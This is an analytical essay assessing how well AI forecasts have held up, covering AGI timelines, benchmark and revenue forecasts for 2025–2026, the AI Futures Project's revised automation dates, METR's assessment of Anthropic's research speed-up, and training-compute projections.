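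The best argument that Kurzweil and Legg had some skill is that their reasoning has held up. Both relied heavily on the steady growth of computing power when many AI researchers expected progress to come mainly from new ideas. They also committed to their dates early and didn't move them as fashions changed, so nobody can say they made many forecasts and kept the best. But AGI has not arrived, and if it comes in 2045, Cotra's date from 2020 will have been closer than either of theirs.

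Kurzweil, Legg and Cotra all thought that computing power would drive progress, yet their dates for AGI spanned about 25 years. Agreeing on the input evidently didn't settle the date, which also depends on how much computing power AGI needs and how fast computing power grows over decades. Cotra's Bio Anchors report was therefore much more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting when AGI would arrive. A funder who took from it only that AGI was about 30 years away would have had no reason to check that estimate, but one who tracked spending, hardware and algorithms every year from 2020 could have noticed within a few years that effective compute was growing too fast for a date in the 2050s.

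## The record of forecasts one or two years ahead

Most of the one- and two-year AI forecasts that can now be checked were too low, and AI passed some of them within months. Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were more accurate, at least in one large survey. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that employment and economic growth would change little.

The oldest of these forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which Karger and colleagues had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well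 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these forecasts with the results. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to predict scores for January 2026.

The LEAP panel began its surveys in June 2025, and Todd joined it in August. In January 2026 Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, published forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

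The table gives central forecasts, except in the first row, which gives probabilities. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun–Oct 2022 | Superforecasters; specialists | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3%; 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
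| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | Same | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same | Same | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same | Same | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Same | Same | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Feb 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
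| Same | Same | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
| Same | Same | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 2025 | LEAP panel | US work hours that use generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Aug 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | 50% task time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November, on new tasks |
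| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public | 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4; 3.5; 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

### Comparing like with like

The forecasts in the last row went out of date fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published an 80% task time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the LEAP survey had closed, and that this was about double the longest when the survey opened. It was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two medians. If recent models have a 50% task time horizon of about 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is now roughly 7 to 10 hours, and all three medians would be too low by a factor of two or three.

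Forecasts for FrontierMath are harder to judge because Epoch replaced the problems with a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of them, according to its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tetlock and Karger report that the median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's first three tiers, and that only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Todd's figure of 94% by September 2026 would mean that models passed both levels about four years early. The correction may explain part of the jump from 40% to 94%, but it can't explain Todd's own miss, because models had passed his forecast of 32% by the end of 2025, on the original problems.

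LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems regularly, and the hard set that LEAP used had only 15. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, or five problems, soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, so the two may be using different sets or models. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecast of 14% was too low on either figure, but the size of the miss is uncertain.

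### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast AI's scores on three other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Specialists assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI later reached. Superforecasters assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

The superforecasters' probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance that the three benchmark results and the Olympiad gold would all happen, since the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, however they were linked. For specialists, the same limit was 8.6%. If the four were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of only about 3 in 100,000, but they were not independent, since one burst of progress could cause all of them. Even at the 2.3% limit, the superforecasters misjudged AI progress as a whole.

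The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A simple extrapolation is therefore a useful baseline for expert forecasts of AI.

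The Forecasting Research Institute has since had some success with such an extrapolation. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future* extended a straight line and projected that AI models would forecast as well as superforecasters in about a year. They probably did by July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though some of that evidence came from preliminary rankings.

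### The survey about 2025

AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, but some of the best-known believers in fast progress predicted too much. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, did worst on RE-Bench because they expected faster progress, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra's forecasts were also somewhat too high on most benchmarks that year.

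Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these contained the outcome. On revenue, only 58% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are weak evidence of forecasting skill, but their subject is closer to what a safety funder needs to know than benchmark scores are.

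### A statistical forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They first estimated a model's general capability from its release date, then converted that estimate into a score. They measured capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI models' answers. The Elo system calculates each model's rating from these choices.

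For the first step, they used only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored, and fitted a straight line:

Elo = c × release date + d

For the second step, they used all the models and fitted an S-shaped curve:

benchmark score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here σ is the same logistic function that Ho and colleagues use for the ECI. The rating can keep rising linearly while the predicted score levels off near its maximum.

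They sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted both equations to the first group and predicted scores in the second, then fitted them to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. This is called an expanding-window backtest because the period used for fitting keeps the same start date and gets longer each time. The typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a composite of other benchmark results reduced the error to 8.2 points, but they chose Elo because almost every public frontier model had a rating.

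The backtest provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead because some of its test periods were only two months long. The January 2026 forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, a typical error of about 12 points. That is only moderately worse than the error in the backtest, despite the longer horizon.

The method did much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched them about a year earlier than expected, at least on the five of seven problems the result covers. The interval contained the outcome but was too wide to be useful for planning. The forecasters had warned that their data came mostly from before reasoning models, which might speed up progress, and that METR had made little effort to get the best performance from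 the models in its RE-Bench data.

A forecast is hard to score unless it specifies the software around the model, which can matter as much as a year of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues built and 62% with the best public one. They therefore forecast 54% with a simple setup and 87%, the figure in the table, with the best setup.

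AI Digest's respondents made almost the same errors as the statistical model on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and were nearly exact on RE-Bench. Readers could see where the model's numbers came from, which was an advantage, but the model was no more accurate than the median forecast of several hundred interested people.

### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's January forecasts included ten tasks that AI could not yet do. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then.

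She scored them on Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August, with a lot of help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, completing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel, a simple kind of video game. A coherent four-minute film seemed on track, and it was unclear whether AI had organised a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI was nowhere near organising a wedding, and only a publishable mathematics paper was close. AI had proved new results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal.

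Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The clearest surprise was in mathematics, but the count of successes supports her overall impression only weakly. If the five expected successes arrived evenly through the year, about three would have come by mid-August. The actual count was four with the visual novel and the mathematics paper included, a third more than expected, or two without them, a third fewer.

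Her numerical forecasts were mixed. She expected the ECI to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and at Epoch's recent estimate of 14 points a year it would reach 168. She also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110bn in December 2026. That will probably be too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100bn by July, according to Todd.

### Why most forecasts were too low

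Todd couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He attributes many of his early errors to this uncertainty. Cotra faced the same problem with the 50% task time horizon, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains. The longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes when she made her forecast. At METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, it would have reached 18 or 19 hours by the end of 2026. At the 109-day doubling time for models since 2024, on the same tasks, it would have reached about 62 hours.

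Cotra chose 24 hours. Averaging the two rates would have given about 34 hours (the halfway point on a logarithmic scale), which is closer to the 40 hours that recent models can reportedly manage. Her mistake was to give the newer rate too little weight.

Todd also misjudged how scores grow near the bottom of a benchmark. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to almost 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one quarter and capability keeps improving at the same pace, a straight line gives 14% after five more quarters, but the S-shaped curve gives about 60%. This may be why LEAP's experts expected only 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The curve flattens near the top, and both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

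Some forecasters also started from old figures. AI Digest's respondents saw a revenue baseline of $4.7bn, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4bn. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the revenue error comes from the old baseline, and the rest comes from underestimating growth.

In the LEAP forecast of AI use at work, panellists were given a baseline of 2% of work hours for November 2024, and most expected 4% by the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%, so the forecast was too low. However, Tetlock and Karger now use a revised baseline of 4.1%. If the outcome is on the revised basis, AI use grew by about 40% instead of doubling, so panellists overestimated its growth.

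Caution also contributed to the low Cybench forecasts. Epoch read respondents' explanations and found that many had stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, when the best single run had solved 29%. This gap was an early sign that scores could rise quickly. Forecasters could also track the share of problems solved at least once on other benchmarks.

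### What renewing the forecasts repaired

While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which had a much higher FrontierMath score than earlier models. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The news removed most of the error, although different people may have answered before and after it. Some forecasters reacted too strongly. Epoch's reviewer still expected a score clearly above 50% as late as May 2025.

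Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his mistakes about trends and benchmark curves, which he had done by the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, he predicted an 80% task time horizon of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, while most of the LEAP panel expected about 3 hours. His figure is much closer to the rough estimate of 7 to 10 hours. This is only one forecast, but he and the panel predicted the same quantity for the same date, so an easier question can't explain the difference.

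Cotra's revision went less well. Less than two months after her January forecast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% task time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She then raised her end-of-year guess from 24 hours to over 100. If the outcome is close to 40 hours, her first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her revised one was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. This comparison is rough because the new METR tasks differ from the old ones and the year isn't over. She was right that 24 hours was too low, but she couldn't tell by how much from a single noisy measurement.

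### How far to trust this record

Almost all of these forecasts cover 2022 to 2026, when AI improved unusually fast. A forecaster who was always too optimistic would have looked good in this period and might do badly in a slower one. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, has a longer record of twelve-month predictions. Of 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 did not, according to its *Predictions* (2026). The predictions don't include probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured.

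The questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because one strong model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once. If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, those questions provide about as much evidence of a forecaster's average bias as two independent questions.

Todd, Cotra and the report's publishers all graded their own predictions. Todd was open about his failures, counting two of his five formal forecasts as far too slow and three as within his range. His favourable verdict on AI company leaders' forecasts is harder to accept. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. But he chose that range after seeing the results, and its upper end is three times its lower end.

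Forecasters did well on employment and economic growth mainly because little happened. Todd and most others expected no large effects by now, and a rule that always predicts no change would have done equally well. But that rule would miss the year in which employment does change, which is the year that matters most to a government. AI Digest's respondents predicted too large a change in public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

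Short-range accuracy has also done little to settle disagreements about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, it was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. Both groups could expect the same scores and still disagree about how far AI with those scores would be from human level.

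## A distant milestone revised every quarter

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will take over the work of developing AI, a distant milestone whose date it revises every few months. Its forecasters moved their dates earlier three times between December 2025 and November 2026. They made the last change after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Three months earlier, the group's model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up that large.

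### The scenario and the forecasts

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, describes in detail a scenario running to the end of 2027, in which AI automates coding at the leading company and then advances to superintelligence during that year. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought the real events would probably come later. When the group published a new model at the end of December 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo described a smaller change, saying that their timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now "a bit longer still". The three years seem to be the gap between the scenario's dates and the new model's, whereas Lifland's own median had moved by one to two years.

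The milestone has changed too. In 2025 Lifland was forecasting a superhuman coder. In December the group switched to the Automated Coder, a similar but slightly easier milestone, which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The November update concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, which AI reaches when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Companies will probably never face either choice, so forecasters could disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone even after it has.

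| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, with progress as fast as technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 | During 2027 |

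Because the milestones changed, comparing the dates understates how far the forecasts moved. Automating research should be harder than automating coding, so Lifland's forecast probably moved by well over two years between August and November. Kokotajlo had previously put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at about the end of 2028, so his forecast moved by at least a year.

The condition added in August also affects the comparison. Until then, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. Part of the August shift could therefore come from dropping an allowance for delay. The condition will also make the forecasts harder to score, because if companies do slow down, as the November authors urge, a late arrival will not show that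 the forecast was wrong.

### From a trend to a date

Like Bio Anchors, the group's model projects effective compute. It converts this into an ECI score, which the August version put at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model calculates when the leading company will have it. As in Davidson's model, effective compute grows faster once AI does more of the research.

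At first, the forecasters set this requirement by choosing a task time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons they wanted other methods. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can move the forecast date a lot.

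Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is now u, the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then

months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

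Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with each estimate.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
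| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The required uplift has little effect on the date, but the present uplift can move it by more than two years. The figure of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study. METR thought the study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. Much of the forecasters' uncertainty about the future comes from how little they know about the present state of AI-assisted coding.

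The third method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the estimates for all three himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might subconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. All three methods also depend on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together.

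### Why the dates moved

| Revision | New data | Changed model | Changed parameters | Changed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* | New model | | Automated Coder replaces superhuman coder |
| April 2026 | Three newly tested models; METR's new task set | | Shorter doubling time; lower requirement (Kokotajlo) | |
| August 2026 | Uplift surveys, revenue, a test of research judgement | Uplift and revenue methods; simulated training runs | Faster progress in research judgement (Lifland) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
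| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | August model restricted to match METR; simpler extrapolations | | Superhuman AI Researcher becomes the main milestone |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's April revision shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% task time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. AI had reached an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours that spring. From that starting point, his old estimates would give a wait of about 66 months, assuming a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours in a year. The faster doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts it further, to just under 42.

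The full model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up, but this rough calculation suggests that the doubling time accounted for about three-quarters of the change. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, and the update mentions no change to his requirement. Part of the drop in doubling time came from METR's new tasks rather than faster progress.

The August revision is much harder to explain from the published dates. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five, but the group had changed its methods, code and condition at the same time. Some changes pushed the medians later. For example, simulating the time needed to train each new model slowed the later stages of progress. The group could have separated these effects by running the April model on the new data before changing anything else.

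### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo also uses *AI 2027* to check the forecasts. The group compares the progress of measured quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, with their progress by the same date in the scenario. If real progress runs at p times the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places T months after publication should arrive after T/p months. A pace of 1 means that the scenario is on schedule.

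In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario ends about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 49 months (32/0.65), which moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%, which by the same calculation puts superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029.

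The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean AI progress sped up. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the choice of average affected the result as much as the next five months of data. By August the group had also removed some older predictions from the comparison and split its estimate of uplift into public and internal figures.

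Some events in the scenario have no obvious pace. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI projects and given high priority to acquiring compute, and the group thinks this has not happened. Its description of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was much closer to what happened. Grading helps find such differences, but using a single pace assumes that everything in the scenario will happen at the same relative speed. In August, AI's uplift to software research was further behind the scenario than the other measures. By November, the group thought that a closely related quantity, AI's effect on the overall speed of progress, was five months ahead of the scenario.

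### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November evidence came from a team that METR placed inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work.

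METR found that the pace had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the acceleration would not be exaggerated.

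METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

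Outsiders could not have calculated the main estimate from public results. Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated a 1.7-times speed-up, and data from unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Zvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could still explain the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

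Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

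Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In its public August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and said that the company might plausibly exceed that figure. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

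Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

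### Was the August model overconfident?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even the August model with Kokotajlo's estimates, the fastest of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large in November.

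The size of the surprise depends on how exact METR's estimates are. The table repeats the calculation with other speeds that METR considered plausible or obtained from other data, and with a lower share for AI.

| Overall speed-up | AI-driven part if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven part if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

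Several plausible combinations give a speed-up well below 1.7. A forecaster who trusted the August model would need strong evidence to abandon it. To raise a 4% probability to 50%, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is at least 1.7 as it would be if the speed-up were smaller. METR's assessment is the best evidence available, but its wide range makes it hard to argue that it is that strong on its own.

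The August model probably still understated the uncertainty about the pace of progress. The forecast was less than three months old, so later shocks had little time to affect its accuracy. Most of the error must have come from misjudging how much AI was already helping, which the forecasters knew was uncertain. Others made a similar mistake. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates influenced Kokotajlo's, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

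The forecasters had tried to allow for mistakes in the model, mainly by setting their own dates later than the model's. Lifland did this because a similar adjustment to the 2025 model had worked well. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August with a median of January 2029 for an Automated Coder, put the probability of one by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%. These adjustments allowed for slower progress than the model predicted, but METR's evidence suggested that progress was faster.

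The forecasters' ranges for the milestone date did better than their medians. In August, the three medians for an Automated Coder were up to 26 months apart, but all three forecasters gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. A planner who considered that chance would have been less surprised in November than one who looked only at the medians. If the milestone arrives in 2027, it will be early in their ranges but still within them.

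More frequent revision could have corrected some of the error. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so a monthly review might have taken some of the new information into account. The more informative private data reached the public only through METR, in redacted form. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the forecasters responded within five days, before the end of the quarter. This is decent evidence for revising forecasts after important news, but weaker evidence for revising them on a fixed quarterly schedule.

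Nobody yet knows whether the new dates are better. The November authors compared several methods:

| Method | Date for Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
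| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The last method relies on a small part of the model's distribution. Under Kokotajlo's estimates, fewer than 4% of the August runs reached the required speed, and those runs will tend to have unusually fast assumptions throughout. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast became slower, because most of the runs that had met the first requirement had grown faster than that. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, and they had no firm explanation of why the August model was wrong.

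They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people who ignored earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI about their internal progress are now overreacting. The same forecaster could make both mistakes, first being too slow to accept early signs of acceleration and then giving too much weight to one striking report.

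### Faster benchmarks and real research

Naam objects that companies' data on real tasks show much slower growth than the usual AI trends. This matters for the group's forecasts because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose good questions and interpret unclear results. METR accepts part of this concern. It warns that its own estimate could overstate the acceleration because Anthropic's index focuses on verifiable tasks. But METR also cites evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

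Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, which suggests that customers find AI increasingly useful for real work. This is only indirect evidence about research ability, because revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and how much it charges them. The interviews at Anthropic are more relevant. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions were still smaller.

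Large gains in individual productivity can produce much smaller gains in overall progress. Suppose AI makes 45% of the work needed to improve a model 12 times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged. The whole process then becomes 1.7 times as fast. Even if that 45% took no time at all, the process would be only about 1.8 times as fast. On this simple account, further acceleration would depend on AI speeding up the remaining 55%. If it can't, extending the recent trend would give dates that are too early.

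METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it said it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If bottlenecks appear, Naam's measures of real work may reveal them before benchmark scores do. The group would then have to move its dates later again, as it did in December 2025.

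## Projecting training compute and its supply

Analysts can project training compute by extending the trend in past training runs. They can also estimate the supply of chips, power and data that developers will be able to get, then calculate the largest run it would allow. Bio Anchors and the AI Futures Project's model both depend on compute projections, so errors in those projections affect their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

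### Extending the trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. That is about 11.5-fold a year. Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* are much lower:

| Estimate | Models and period | Growth per year | Growth over eight years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
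| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 11.5-fold | 320 million-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Notable models, 2010–2022 | About 4-fold | 66,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 80,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Models in the top ten at release, 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 97,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models in the top ten at release, 2020–2024 | 5-fold | 390,000-fold |

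A planner who kept using OpenAI's rate would have projected 2.3 times as much growth as a fivefold annual rate gives after one year, and about 800 times as much after eight years.

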